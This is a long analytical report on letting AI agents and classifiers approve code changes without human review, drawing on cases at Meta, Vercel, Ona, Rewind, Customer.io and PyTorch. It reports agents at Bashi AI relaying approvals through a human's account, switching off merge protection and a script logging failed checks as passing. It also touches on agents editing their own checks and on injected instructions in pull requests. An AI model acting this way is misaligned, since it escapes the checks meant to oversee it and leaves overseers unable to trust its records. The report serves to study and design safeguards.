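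Over the previous 60 days, a RACER runbook must also have caused no production incidents, had low rates of reverts and human rejections, and merged enough changes for those figures to be meaningful. Adams and colleagues don't say how low the rates must be or how many changes are enough. Each runbook has its own daily cap, ranging from 10 changes to 2,000 for high-volume jobs with an established safety record.

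A blocklist permanently bars certain runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. It also bars runbooks with particular words in their names, such as "test", to stop agents from changing the test infrastructure without human oversight. This rule is crude because a runbook that alters tests would get past it if its name contained none of those words.

RADAR then compares the change's risk score with a percentile threshold. P5 admits only the safest 5% of changes, P20 the safest 20% and P50 the safest half. Runbooks that Meta has put on an approved list because of their strong records get P50, while other runbooks and AI tools get P20. Changes written by people get P5, the strictest default. The paper doesn't explain why, but people's changes vary more than those of a runbook, which does one narrow job repeatedly.

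Organisations within Meta can set their own thresholds. One has relaxed its threshold for automated changes so far that the score effectively filters nothing, which leaves the filtering to the AI review. The paper also says that this organisation uses P50 for its approved runbooks, so it is unclear which rule applied when.

In the AI review, a language model reads the code and sorts each part of the change into safe or risky categories. Safe categories include formatting, comments, extra logging and the removal of unused code, while risky ones include logic errors, security weaknesses and large structural changes. The model can approve the change only if it places every part in a safe category and reports a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. If it finds any sign of risk, the change goes to a human reviewer.

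The 8 is the model's rating of its own confidence, so it doesn't mean the model is right 80% of the time. Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes rated 8 turn out to be faulty.

An automated change that passes all its checks waits for a configurable period, during which a person can still reject it, and then merges.

RADAR handles changes written by people slightly differently. The author must have a suitable role and belong to an on-call rotation, the group that responds when the service fails. Software engineering interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. If the change passes, the author can merge it at once and a colleague will review it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria to decide whether to waive that later review. The author can always choose to wait for a human review before merging.

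| | Deterministic codemod | AI codemod | RACER runbook | Human author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI review of each change | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual risk threshold | None | P20 | P20, or P50 if on the approved list | P5 |
| Clean 60-day record | No | No | Yes | No |
| Daily cap | No | No | Yes | No |

### What Meta's results can support

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed were reverted one-third as often as other changes and caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often. This is good evidence that a large company can automatically merge hundreds of thousands of low-risk changes without an obvious rise in harm. It is much weaker evidence that RADAR's checks are as good as a human reviewer's, because Meta chose these changes for being safe.

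The test by Abreu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much that selection matters. Under Meta's normal review process, the riskier half of changes caused 84.6% of severe incidents and the safer half caused 15.4%, so the safer half had less than a fifth of the riskier half's incident rate. RADAR also admits only certain sources and kinds of change. The rest of the gap could come from that restriction, from improvements to the score or from the AI review, but Meta's figures don't show how much each contributed. The gap is also much larger for incidents than for reverts, as one would expect from a filter trained to predict incidents.

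A fairer test would send a random half of the changes that RADAR was ready to merge to human reviewers. Adams and colleagues didn't do this. As a partial substitute, experts examined every incident and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, though this reading depends on an ambiguous footnote. Comparing RADAR with human review is the right approach, but the experts presumably already knew what had gone wrong.

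The rates also cover every change RADAR reviewed, including 203,570 that it did not merge. Some of those probably merged after human review, but any that their authors abandoned could not have caused an incident, so counting them lowers the rate. In the worst case, none of them merged, and RADAR's own merges would have had about 54% of the usual revert rate and one thirty-first of the usual incident rate, assuming the comparison group contains only merged changes. Both rates would still be low, but the revert result would be much less striking.

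Meta also raised the ceiling during the rollout by moving a risk threshold from P25 to P50. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR then approved 60.31% of eligible changes, and conclude that the move increased automation without reducing safety. They don't give the earlier approval rate, so readers can't tell how much it rose. A filter that admitted only the safest half of eligible changes could not approve 60% of them, so the percentile must refer to a wider group of changes, or many changes must skip the score.

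The safety figures are a bigger problem because they combine changes from before and after the move. If 400,000 changes came before it and caused one incident per 10,000, and 135,000 came after it and caused four per 10,000, the incident rate would have quadrupled, but the combined rate would be only about 1.8 per 10,000. A low combined rate therefore doesn't rule out a large increase after the move. Meta may well have watched the rate after the move and seen no change, but the published numbers don't show whether it changed. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.

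They also report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%" compared with human review. This can't be literally true, since a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, which would make RADAR's time about 77% shorter. The other figure, a 35% reduction in the median time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review, is at least possible.

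### How a ceiling could build trust

None of these studies measured whether a ceiling makes engineers trust an agent more or makes their trust more accurate, but there are good reasons to think it could.

A ceiling limits what the team can lose, so it is reasonable to rely on the agent a little before knowing how good it is. Suppose the shop reviews the merged help-page changes every five working days, and an update to the agent makes 20% of its changes faulty. With a cap of ten changes a day, the team will find about ten faulty changes among 50. If the agent could merge 200 a day, the team would find about 200 among 1,000. The cap doesn't make each fault less harmful, so the shop also needs to exclude the login and payment code. Developers tend to want agents whose actions are bounded and reversible, and a ceiling like this provides some of both.

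A conservative ceiling also makes the agent's record easier to interpret. If the team let the agent change anything and had to undo 12 changes in three months, it might not know whether the problem was the agent's database work, its page layouts or a general decline. If all 12 were changes to help pages, merged under the same rules, the team would know which permission to reconsider. RADAR keeps a separate record for each runbook for this reason. If two runbooks make identical edits, RADAR will block the one with a history of reverts and let the other continue.

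However, automatic approval can make part of that record less informative. While people are reading a runbook's changes, a low rate of human rejection is some evidence that the work is good. Once those changes merge automatically, people can reject them only during the delay. If nobody reads them then, the rejection rate will be close to zero however bad the work is.

A ceiling can also save reviewers' attention for riskier work, where a randomised trial at Meta suggests extra attention is worthwhile. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports the trial, which covered more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%. In the treatment group, Meta assigned each change an additional reviewer and warned authors who tried to merge without resolving the risk. Reviewers left more comments and authors made more revisions. The share of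 changes whose final version was no longer high-risk rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%.

That outcome is a lower predicted risk, and the trial's main results don't include whether fewer incidents followed. The trial also didn't test how reviewers use the time they save by not reading easy changes. They might study the difficult ones more closely or write code instead. A manager who wants closer review of difficult changes will probably have to ask for it.

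### What success on easy changes leaves unknown

The weakness of a conservative ceiling is that the agent builds its record on work that was unlikely to go wrong. Jarmak (2026) argues in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that evidence should not transfer between classes of action. Hundreds of successful service restarts, for example, are no evidence that an agent can safely replace the passwords and keys a system depends on. A restart is usually easy to repeat, while a mistake with the keys could lock operators out of the system they need to repair.

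This is right about the agent's skill, but easy changes also test the arrangements around the agent. After a month of automatic merges to the help pages, the shop will know whether its path restrictions work, whether anyone looks at the waiting changes and how long a revert takes. It will need to know these things before it allows riskier changes.

The same weakness applies within a task class when a team raises a risk threshold. A clean record at P25 covers only the safest quarter of changes, and moving to P50 admits the next quarter. The team's past human reviews of changes in that second quarter are more relevant evidence, including how often reviewers found a serious fault.

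### When a low ceiling outlives its reason

A low ceiling also holds up safe work, which is easy to overlook because nobody files an incident report when a safe change waits three days for review. Meta, for example, restricted code changes during busy periods such as the winter holidays to reduce the chance of an outage when many engineers were away. These code freezes prevented some failures, but they also stopped a great deal of harmless work.

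Meta originally developed the Diff Risk Score to let low-risk changes through. In the 2023 winter freeze, Meta used it to hold back only 16% of changes, and engineers could merge a held change with a good enough reason. Mockus and colleagues report that Meta merged 42% more changes than in the previous winter and had 52% fewer outages. Other improvements between the two years may have contributed to the drop in outages, but the comparison still shows that a broad restriction can remain in place long after a narrower one would be enough. Meta (2025) says it merged more than 10,000 changes during one major event in 2024 that a freeze would have blocked, with minimal effect on its services.

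According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Code team tries to cut unnecessary review by looking for the minimum human review time that doesn't raise reverts or incidents. The team began doing this only after it had high review coverage and deep reviews. A team that can't yet tell whether its reverts and incidents are rising can't find that minimum.

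A ceiling may also be low because nobody has reconsidered it. The 54 automated merges in *Collaborator or Assistant?* could reflect careful judgements about risk, but could equally reflect default settings. It helps to record the reason for each restriction and a date for reviewing it. If the rule is "No changes to the checkout page until we have tests for discounts", a later team will know when to lift it. Without that condition, the rule could stay in place for years after someone has written the tests.

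### Limits that good behaviour should not loosen

Some restrictions should stay however well the agent performs. Jarmak argues that certain actions should always need human authorisation. These include irreversible actions and those that could do very widespread damage, when the possible harm from a mistake is greater than the agent's record can justify. Serious failures may be so rare that a team could never observe enough attempts to show the risk is acceptable. In Jarmak's own systems, restarting a service needs no approval, but deleting a branch (a separate line of work on the code) needs fresh confirmation every time.

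Jarmak acknowledges that there is little evidence on how to widen agents' authority, so this argument rests mainly on the size of the possible loss. It also allows a team to change the action itself. If the shop sets up backups that the agent can't reach and practises restoring them, deleting old customer records becomes easier to undo. The shop might then reasonably move that task out of the permanent group. The backups would justify that change, regardless of how well the agent had behaved.

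The case for stopping agents from changing the rules that govern them is even stronger. An agent's record is useful only if the checks behind it were working. If the agent can turn off a test or approve its own changes, a long run of successful merges may show only that no checks were left to block them.

Bashi AI, a London startup with a technical lead and two other engineers, required someone other than the author to approve every change to the main code. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), written by the technical lead, examines 263 merges from two weeks in October 2026. All of them had a valid approval on record, but for 71 the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had set the agents up to relay approvals this way. GitHub's records couldn't show which decisions Manji had made and which Manji had left to an agent.

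In the days before, agents had also switched off the protection around individual merges, and a merge script had recorded failed checks as passing. The agents could change the protection because the account they used had permission to administer it. To anyone who looked only at the approvals, the team would have appeared to be following its own rules.

Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026), in *From Assistance to Agency*, draw a similar line in the systems that build, test and release software. They distinguish working within the rules, such as repairing a failing build, from changing the rules, such as who must approve a release or how many errors should trigger a return to the old version. They examined research prototypes and publicly documented commercial products and found none that let an agent change the rules without human approval. Their study was not a systematic review, and it relied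 partly on vendors' documentation. Bashi AI's experience shows that what agents do in practice can differ from what the official design allows.

Barnes and colleagues also warn that small extensions of authority can add up. A team might let an agent repair code, then the tests that check the code, and then the settings that determine which tests must pass. Each step could look sensible after the last one succeeded. By the end, the agent would control whether its own work counts as correct, though nobody had decided to allow that. A permanent limit on changes to the checks would stop this at the second step.

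A written rule will not stop an agent that has the permissions to break it. Manji recommends that agents' credentials give them no access to the controls that govern them. At the shop, this would mean giving the agent its own account, which could not approve pull requests or edit the protection settings. The team should then have the agent attempt a forbidden merge in a safe copy of the system, first with the approval system fully on and then with part of it turned off. The second test checks for a flaw like the one in the approval queue Jarmak built, which looked secure until an audit found that some scripts skipped it whenever a required component was missing.

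## Introducing automatic approval in stages

If a team turns on automatic approval for everything below its ceiling on the day it sets one, it won't know how well its human reviewers were doing, how often the new system misjudges a change, or what result should make it stop. Commercial products make it easy to start this way. GitHub's Copilot needs only a change of settings, and in November 2026 Anthropic released a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests, according to *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026).

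Vercel, which hosts websites and sells tools to web developers, tried to answer those questions first. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, describe what it did in a repository that holds its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages, dashboards and internal tools. Engineers there open more than 400 pull requests a week, and every one used to need a person's approval.

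### What reviewers were doing before

Vercel began by measuring its existing reviews. Pull requests took an average of 29 hours to merge once they were ready for review. Reviewers approved over half of them without a comment and 18% in under five minutes. Engineers later reverted 1.7% of changes.

Phamous and colleagues conclude that compulsory review was "theater", but these figures don't establish that. A reviewer may read a correct change closely and have nothing to add, and five minutes is enough for a one-line fix. Engineers may also take more care when they know a colleague will read their work. Researchers could check for careless reviews by looking at the changes that engineers later reverted. If reviewers had approved 80% of those without a comment, compared with about half of all changes, the silent approvals would look careless.

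Ona, which sells coding agents, spent two weeks looking for pull requests to which the human reviewer had added nothing beyond approval. *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) describes how the company turned what those changes had in common into six criteria. A low-risk change must edit fewer than 1,000 lines and avoid areas such as database structure, infrastructure or login code. This is a good way to find where review adds little, but it can also pick out changes where the reviewer missed a fault, so the team needs to check what happened to the changes after they merged.

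Ona had considered automatic approval because its engineers accepted 88% of the agent's review comments. That figure covers only the problems the agent raised, but the safety of its approvals depends on the problems it misses, and there could be many of those even if its comments are excellent.

Without a baseline, a team has only its memory to compare with when someone asks, months later, whether automatic approval has made the code worse. Teams are tempted to skip the baseline because everyone already knows that review is slow, and measuring it delays the remedy. Changing several things at once can spoil the comparison even when a team has a baseline. Ona changed how it assigned reviewers at the same time as it introduced automatic approval, so it can't tell how much of the improvement came from each.

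### Stop conditions

Before the trial, Vercel decided to stop it if the revert rate exceeded 5.1% (three times the baseline), if engineers rolled back the live site to an earlier version more than 7.2 times a week, or if the team's mood turned negative.

Such limits are much easier to agree on beforehand. After a month of fast merges, nobody wants the old queue back, and each failure will have a plausible excuse. Rewind, which backs up companies' data, also set its conditions in advance. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) says the company chose objective criteria so that nobody, including North, could push the rollout forward out of enthusiasm.

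However, Vercel's revert limit was too loose to protect against a decline in the quality of low-risk changes. At 400 changes a week, the 5.1% limit is about 20 reverts. Suppose 58% of the changes, or 232, merge unread, and the other 168 keep the old revert rate of 1.7%, which gives about 3 reverts. The unread changes could then produce 17 more, a revert rate of over 7%, before the total reached the limit. Low-risk changes that people reviewed during the trial had a revert rate of 0.39%. Even if Vercel applied the 5.1% limit to unread changes alone, their revert rate could have reached 13 times that of the reviewed ones without ending the trial.

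A team can set a tighter limit by running its classifier on past changes and calculating the revert rate of those it labels low-risk. If about two in 500 were reverted, the team might pause automatic approval at six in 500. Phamous and colleagues mention a more useful 1% safety threshold in their results, but leave it out of their list of stop conditions. Their rollback figures are also inconsistent, because a limit of 7.2 implies a baseline of 2.4 a week, but the results give it as 2.8.

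Besides limits on rates, a team needs a rule for single events that should stop automatic approval. If a change that nobody read exposed customers' passwords, the revert rate would barely move, but the team should still stop. A team without stop conditions will probably end up arguing, after its first serious incident, about whether that incident is reason enough to stop.

### How the classifier works

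Vercel's classifier uses Google's Gemini model to label each pull request high-risk or low-risk from its title, description and edited lines. High-risk changes involve authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure. Low-risk changes involve styling, tests, documentation, refactoring or features that are still switched off. Two fixed rules override the model. Changes to 100 or more files are always high-risk, and changes to certain protected files always need a human reviewer. Each assessment costs about five cents.

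The model must first copy out lines from the change as evidence, then explain its reasoning and list what changed, and give the label last. Language models write their answers in sequence, so the label can draw on the evidence that comes before it. If the label came first, the model might choose quotations just to justify it.

Vercel tuned the classifier to prefer false "high-risk" labels, which lead to unnecessary reviews, to false "low-risk" ones, which let risky changes go live unread. Suppose a review takes 15 minutes, and a risky change that merges unread loses the team two hours on average, including the many that do no harm and the few that cause an outage. If reviewers caught every problem, it would be worth reviewing any change with more than a one-in-eight chance of being risky. If they caught only half, the threshold would be one in four. Sending more changes to review therefore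 helps less when reviewers aren't very attentive, which is another reason to measure their work first.

The classifier labelled 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes high-risk, compared with 0.2% of styling changes and 0.4% of documentation changes. A team would want roughly this pattern, but about one in twelve security changes still received a low-risk label. Some of those may have been harmless, and the protected-files rule may have caught others. Phamous and colleagues don't report how many of these security changes merged unread.

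One rule fits poorly with this preference for caution. The model labels a change low-risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the edited lines, but the evidence may be elsewhere in the code. For example, the online shop's agent edited a single number to extend the life of password-reset links. If the setting had been called "link minutes" and the pull request "Make links last an hour", the model would have had no evidence to quote, because the connection to login codes was in a different file.

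The rule has a practical purpose, because few changes contain proof that they are safe, and a classifier that required proof might send almost everything to a person. A team could instead let the model answer "unclear" and have a person review those changes. Mirage's *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included* describes a similar default, in which the system requests changes unless the AI reviewer clearly approves. Vercel sends a change to a person if the model fails or returns an invalid answer, but it treats a failure to find risk as a pass.

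Someone could also hide instructions to the model inside a pull request. Vercel removes invisible characters from the text, limits the model to two answers, and never automatically approves changes from unfamiliar authors. Phamous and colleagues say that a successful attack would at worst get one low-risk change approved. That understates the danger, because an attacker would try to get a high-risk change labelled as low-risk.

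### Silent classification

For about three weeks, Vercel had the classifier label every pull request while people still reviewed them all. The team compared the labels with its own judgement and adjusted the classifier's instructions until it met accuracy targets, which the company hasn't published. A wrong label does very little harm at this stage, so it is the safest time to find the classifier's mistakes.

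Each pull request displayed its label as an information-only check, so the trial wasn't entirely silent. A reviewer who sees "low risk" may read less carefully, which would make their approval poor evidence that the label was right. It is better to hide the labels until the team has finished comparing them with reviewers' decisions.

Before building the system, Rewind simulated AI reviews of about 3,000 past pull requests to estimate how many the AI would approve, where it would disagree with people and how much it would cost. It then ran the finished system for a week on more than 400 repositories, posting verdicts that had no effect. People had to agree with the AI at least 90% of the time before it could approve anything. North reports that during the trial week and the first week of live use, when a person also reviewed a change the AI had approved, they agreed with the AI about 99% of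 the time.

Agreeing with reviewers is a fairly easy test, though. If reviewers approve 95 of every 100 changes, an AI that approved everything would agree with them 95% of the time. A harder test is to run the AI on changes that engineers later reverted and count how many it approves. At Vercel's volume and revert rate, three months of work would supply about 90 such changes. The team should set some of them aside until it has finished adjusting the AI's instructions, because a classifier usually does better on the examples it was tuned on than on new ones.

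The silent trial is hard to defend while the review queue is growing. For three weeks the classifier saves nobody any time, and its first hundred labels may all look right. But only a handful of those hundred changes may be risky, too few to show how well the classifier catches them. A team that skips the trial will find the same errors after launch, either as faults in the live service or as harmless changes stuck in the queue. The team also won't know whether the classifier has got worse or always made those errors.

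### Labels that engineers can dispute

Next, Vercel's agent began commenting on every pull request with the label and the reason for it. Engineers could click a link marked "Incorrect?", which sent the case to the team that ran the classifier. If the engineer was right, the team added the pull request to its test examples.

People who work on a piece of code often know things that the team running the classifier doesn't, such as that a harmless-looking page also supplies data for invoices. Visible labels let them point out mistakes before anything depends on the labels. But if engineers only have a link for complaints, their silence could mean that they agree with a label or that they never read it. The settings in *Adopt splice/pr-risk-classifier (classify + feedback + cycle-time)* address this by giving engineers one command to agree with a label and another to dispute it, while every pull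 request still needs an engineer's review.

Engineers are also likely to complain more about false "high-risk" labels than about false "low-risk" ones. An engineer has a reason to object when the classifier marks her styling fix as high-risk, because she will soon have to wait for a reviewer. She has less reason to object when it marks her risky change as low-risk, so the team has to search for those errors itself.

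Assembled, a company that makes customer support software, introduced automatic approval in stages with a small group of testers. Wang (2026) reports in *Code review bottlenecks* that the company first automatically approved changes that only touched tests. This went well, but only a handful of changes qualified each week. Assembled then built a broader system in which the testers reported both mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals. The team that owned the policy also reviewed every pull request and compared its own decision with the AI's.

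That team found that its first policy was far too strict, with many restrictions that added no meaningful safety. It had expected to find that it was approving too much. Wang warns that an overly strict policy fails unnoticed, because engineers try it twice, get refused and stop asking. The team then saves no time and stops learning where the policy is wrong. If the policy is too loose, engineers send work through it because its checks are lax, and faults build up in the shared code.

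Engineers also change their work to suit the rules. At Assembled, they began to include better descriptions and evidence of testing, and to split large changes into smaller ones. Those are improvements, but the same incentive could lead someone to make a risky change sound harmless. For this reason, Ona doesn't let engineers classify their own changes.

Visible labels are still useful after a successful silent trial, because the team running the classifier knows how accurate it is but other engineers don't. If those engineers first see a label when it blocks their work, or when it has just allowed a merge they would have stopped, they are likely to complain to each other rather than to the team that can correct the classifier.

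### Automatic approval and its results

In the last stage, Vercel's agent approved low-risk changes, which could then merge without a human reviewer. High-risk changes received a warning and still needed a person's approval. Engineers could ask for a review of any change.

Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that people reviewed anyway. Vercel calls the reviewed changes a control group and says that skipping review made no measurable difference, but with so few reverts, only a large difference would have been measurable.

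The groups weren't comparable either, because engineers chose which changes to have reviewed. If they asked for help with the ones that worried them, the reviewed changes were harder from the start and might have been reverted more often without review. Sending a random share of the changes to human reviewers would have avoided this problem, but Vercel, like Meta, didn't do that.

It is also unclear what the 58% in the article's title refers to. Phamous and colleagues say it is the share of all pull requests that merge without a human reviewer. But 671 is 57% of the 1,184 low-risk changes in the trial, and the share of all changes must have been lower. The 58% may describe only low-risk changes, or it may come from later weeks in which more of them skipped review.

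The company also compared its figures from before and after the change:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from ready for review to merge | 29 hours | 10.9 hours |
| Time to first review of large, high-risk changes | 24.7 hours | 9.0 hours |
| Pull requests per reviewer per week | 13 | just over 5 |
| High-risk changes that reviewers rubber-stamped | 12.4% | 11.9% |
| Reviews that raised a security concern | 6.3% | 27.2% |
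| Rollbacks of the live site per week | 2.8 | 1.9 |

The most valuable result may be that risky changes got their first review sooner, which makes sense because reviewers had less than half as many pull requests to read. It is less certain that they reviewed them better. They still rubber-stamped about one in eight high-risk changes, almost the same share as before. They mentioned security far more often, but the agent was now posting a warning on every high-risk change, which may have prompted this. The figures don't show whether reviewers found more real problems.

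One rollback followed an incident caused by a change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had labelled the change high-risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it. Human approval doesn't make a change safe, but a single case isn't enough to conclude that the classifier assesses risk more accurately than people do.

Vercel's results come from one codebase, much of it website pages, where people can often spot a fault quickly and undo it easily. The revert rate doesn't count faults that engineers fixed with a new change or those that took more than a few weeks to appear. Vercel also sells the agent it tested. These limits don't make the figures wrong, but a team that runs a payments system should not expect to reproduce them.

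Engineers chose to have 43% of low-risk changes reviewed, and 70% of those reviews produced no comments. Some of these reviews may have been requested out of habit. Vercel's explanation is that some teams value review for collaboration and sharing knowledge. *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*, by the PyTorch maintainer Edward Yang (ezyang, 2025), similarly treats review as a way for people to reach agreement. If that is the purpose, a low fault rate is no reason to stop reviewing. About 150 of the voluntary reviews did produce comments, and engineers got no such feedback on the 671 changes that went unread.

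Reviewers requested corrections to low-risk changes 0.9% of the time, which Vercel used as one measure of disagreement with the classifier. This rate is reassuring only about the changes that people read.

Changes that are approved automatically need a follow-up check after they merge. Without one, a team will learn only about the faults that customers notice. The check is tempting to skip when the launch has gone well, because reading merged changes seems to bring back the work that the team has just got rid of. At Mirage, a person reviews all merged AI-approved changes each week. Assembled started with daily checks of its approvals and reduced them as its confidence grew.

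An approval should also apply only to the version the AI read. Otherwise, an agent could get a spelling correction approved and then add a change to the checkout page. GitHub cancels Copilot's approval if anyone adds to the pull request afterwards, as it does with a human reviewer's.

Mawer (2026) argues in *Claude Approvals* that an agent can soundly approve pull requests under a policy the team writes, but that a classifier should only add reviewers, never remove them. Vercel's system breaks this rule because a "low-risk" label from its classifier lets a change skip review. A team that followed the rule could use fixed criteria, such as a list of files, to decide which changes need no reviewer, and use the classifier only to send some of those changes to a person. A mistaken "low-risk" label would then not remove a required review, but simple criteria might leave more easy changes waiting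 for review.

Mawer also criticises the permissive starter policy of Claude Approvals, Anthropic's approval agent, because it doesn't protect the files that steer a team's agents. Those files are often ordinary written instructions, so a classifier could easily mistake them for documentation. A team should list them by name among the files that always need a human reviewer.

### PyTorch starts with trusted authors

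GreenLight, PyTorch's version of RADAR, limits automatic approval mainly by who wrote the change. Under the plan in PyTorch's May playbook for AI coding (PyTorch, 2026), a change is eligible only if its author is a maintainer who can already approve changes to the same files. The project already trusts these maintainers to review colleagues' changes to that code, so the new risk is that nobody else checks their own changes.

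The playbook presents this as a way to remove friction from pull requests that are already easy to review, without lowering the project's standards. Its other rules help support that claim. When AI writes the code, the pull request's author should still read every line and is responsible for all of it. If maintainers follow this rule, one expert human has read each change that GreenLight approves. Anyone who wants to submit a large batch of agent-written fixes should first get agreement that they are worth the reviewers' time.

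PyTorch doesn't accept unreviewed AI code in its main repository. Engineers can experiment with it in separate repositories, where a mistake does less harm. Even there, someone must own the code and understand its design, and an AI reviewer must approve it. A person must also design a boundary that separates the code from everything else, so that the team could throw it away and start again.

A first stage like this shows how the AI reviewer performs when the author can notice its mistakes. The playbook predates GreenLight's launch, so it has no results, but PyTorch's maintainers have already had to correct an AI reviewer that was too strict. Yang (2026), in *AI Agents*, found Claude "overly aggressive as a code reviewer" and wrote guidance on when a problem should block a change. One of its rules is to fix pre-existing problems separately.

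If GreenLight does well, the team will face pressure to extend it to outside contributors. A good record among maintainers would be weak evidence that it would work for outsiders, because that record would partly reflect the maintainers' own skill. A team that extended it anyway might blame the AI reviewer for a rise in faults that came from the change in contributors.

### Customer.io approves harder changes on stronger evidence

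Customer.io, which makes customer messaging software, lets its AI approve more complicated changes if there is good evidence that they are safe. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates describes an assessment in three steps. The AI first rates the change's complexity from the number of lines, files and components in it. It then raises that rating if the change affects a sensitive area such as security. Finally, it considers evidence such as tests, monitoring and a plan for undoing the change.

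Judging a change's complexity before looking at its test results stops good tests from making a complex change look simple. A routine change needs only basic evidence, and one that spans several components needs strong evidence. Critical changes, such as those to infrastructure, always go to a person.

In Bates's example, a developer wrote a job to find inactive users, and the job sent each user's record to an outside service. It needed only an ID and some activity figures, but the record also contained the user's name and email address, which the service would have stored. The tests passed, but the AI followed the data through the code, found the leak and referred the change to a person. The catch is impressive, but the company chose the example, and Bates doesn't say how many similar faults the AI missed.

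The AI approves over 60% of pull requests. In three months it approved more than 500, with no production incidents. The median time to merge was 3.5 hours for all changes before the rollout and 33 minutes for those the AI approved. Some of that difference arises because the AI approves the easier changes. High-risk changes took about a day to approve, which Bates regards as proper scrutiny. They may always have taken that long, since there is no separate baseline for them.

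Bates doesn't describe a silent trial or stop conditions, or give a revert rate, though Customer.io may have had all three. Without these details, another team can't tell whether the approval rules were right from the start or improved after mistakes, or how many incidents the company would have tolerated. The clean record isn't enough to judge the rules by, because even if one in every 1,000 approved changes caused an incident, the first 500 would more likely than not pass without one.

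## Reaching agreement in the team and keeping responsibility clear

An engineer who relies on an agent also makes a choice for everyone who shares the code. Suppose an engineer at the online shop comes to trust her agent and goes from opening 10 pull requests a week to 25. If each takes 20 minutes to review, her colleagues have five more hours of reviewing to do each week. If they can't spare the time, they will read less carefully, and when a fault gets through, the person on call may be someone who would never have relied on the agent.

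Individual habits can also combine badly. An engineer may skim the agent's code because a colleague will review it, while the colleague skims it because the engineer has presumably read it already. Each habit is reasonable if the other person is careful, but when both people skim, nobody reads the change carefully. A team therefore needs to agree on how it will rely on agents.

### How reliance moves work and risk to other people

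In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers report that AI-assisted coding has made reviewing more of a burden. They blame the number, size and quality of pull requests, pressure to be productive, and colleagues who take too little care of their own changes. Developers who had adopted AI review tools reported no less difficulty keeping up. The tools may still help, because the most overloaded teams may be the most likely to adopt them.

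*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) measured a similar shift in open-source projects after they adopted GitHub Copilot. The least active contributors submitted 17.7% more pull requests. Core contributors, the most active quarter, did 6.5% more reviews and made 19% fewer commits (saved sets of changes), which suggests they gave up some of their own work to check other people's.

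Core developers also seem to check agents' work a little more carefully than others do. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) examined 9,427 agent pull requests from open-source projects, using data up to August 2025. They ranked developers by the share of their project's pull requests they had written or reviewed, and classed the top fifth as core and the rest as peripheral. Peripheral developers merged 19.1% of agents' changes without running any automated checks, compared with 11.2% for core developers. Core developers also edited more of the agents' changes before accepting them (28.3% against 23.5%) and left slightly more review comments.

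These differences are modest, and some may come from the projects rather than the people, since a small project may have no automated checks to run. In 93% of the accepted changes, the developer who gave the agent its task also merged the result. A colleague may have reviewed some of these first, but merging itself did not require a second person to agree. If a team leaves checking to each engineer's judgement, the engineers who know the code least will probably check the least. Making the automated checks compulsory would close that gap.

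### An agent that started with too much initiative

Engineers may also resent an agent if they had no say in how much freedom it has. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people from 11 teams at a large technology company in June and July 2026. Eleven were software engineers, and the others were research scientists, program managers and a product manager. They had used the agent under study for between a week and five months. The researchers deliberately included both people who had a good opinion of it and people who had a bad one.

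The agent mainly did general team work rather than coding. It had its own account in the team's chats, documents and code repositories, where it summarised discussions, scheduled meetings and filed bug reports. It could do all this without being asked.

Participants felt that an agent should earn this kind of initiative. One compared the agent to a junior employee, who gets easy tasks first and more power after doing them well. Another said, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space". Early mistakes had lasting effects. One participant learned not to trust the agent and began to ignore it, while another felt obliged to watch everything it did. The agent also once filled a document with mistaken comments, and many developers spent part of the next morning working through them.

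Some teams set their own limits on the agent. One treated it as a new hire and gave it low-stakes tasks in the team's chat, where colleagues could correct it. Even this gradual approach was difficult because the agent's abilities were uneven. It could be very good at debugging but very bad at judging when to speak, so people could learn little from its success at one task about how it would do on the next.

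Formal consent didn't guarantee agreement. Every team member had signed a consent form, but one participant described the agent as "thrust upon us". Another couldn't remember anyone agreeing to receive private messages from it, although it could start private conversations only with people on a list the team controlled. People who felt they had a say were more patient with the agent's failures.

The agent could also make it less clear who was dealing with a problem. One participant noticed that when the agent responded to a request for help in the chat, colleagues assumed someone was handling it and said nothing. A coding agent could have the same effect if its review comments make a pull request look as though someone has already dealt with it.

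The study explains well why people objected, but it relies on their own accounts and didn't measure whether introducing the agent gradually left teams better off. The researchers worked for the same organisation as the agent's developers, though the developers saw only anonymised quotes and the findings.

Google's DORA research programme had given similar advice two years earlier. *Fostering developers' trust in generative artificial intelligence* (Storer, DeBellis and colleagues, 2024) told leaders to encourage the use of AI without forcing it, publish a clear policy, strengthen reviews and tests, give developers time to practise, and help them picture how their jobs would change. Employees who thought their organisation was open about its use of AI trusted the tools more, but most of the people interviewed weren't sure whether their organisation had a policy.

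The advice about policy and choice is still good, but its aim was to raise trust so that developers would use AI more. A team needs trust that matches the agent's reliability, which sometimes means trusting the agent less. Storer and colleagues also found that developers trusted AI more when they thought their organisation's reviews and tests were rigorous. This looks a lot like the "trust laundering" that Baltes and colleagues describe, in which people accept the AI's work because they trust the checks that follow.

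### What review does besides finding faults

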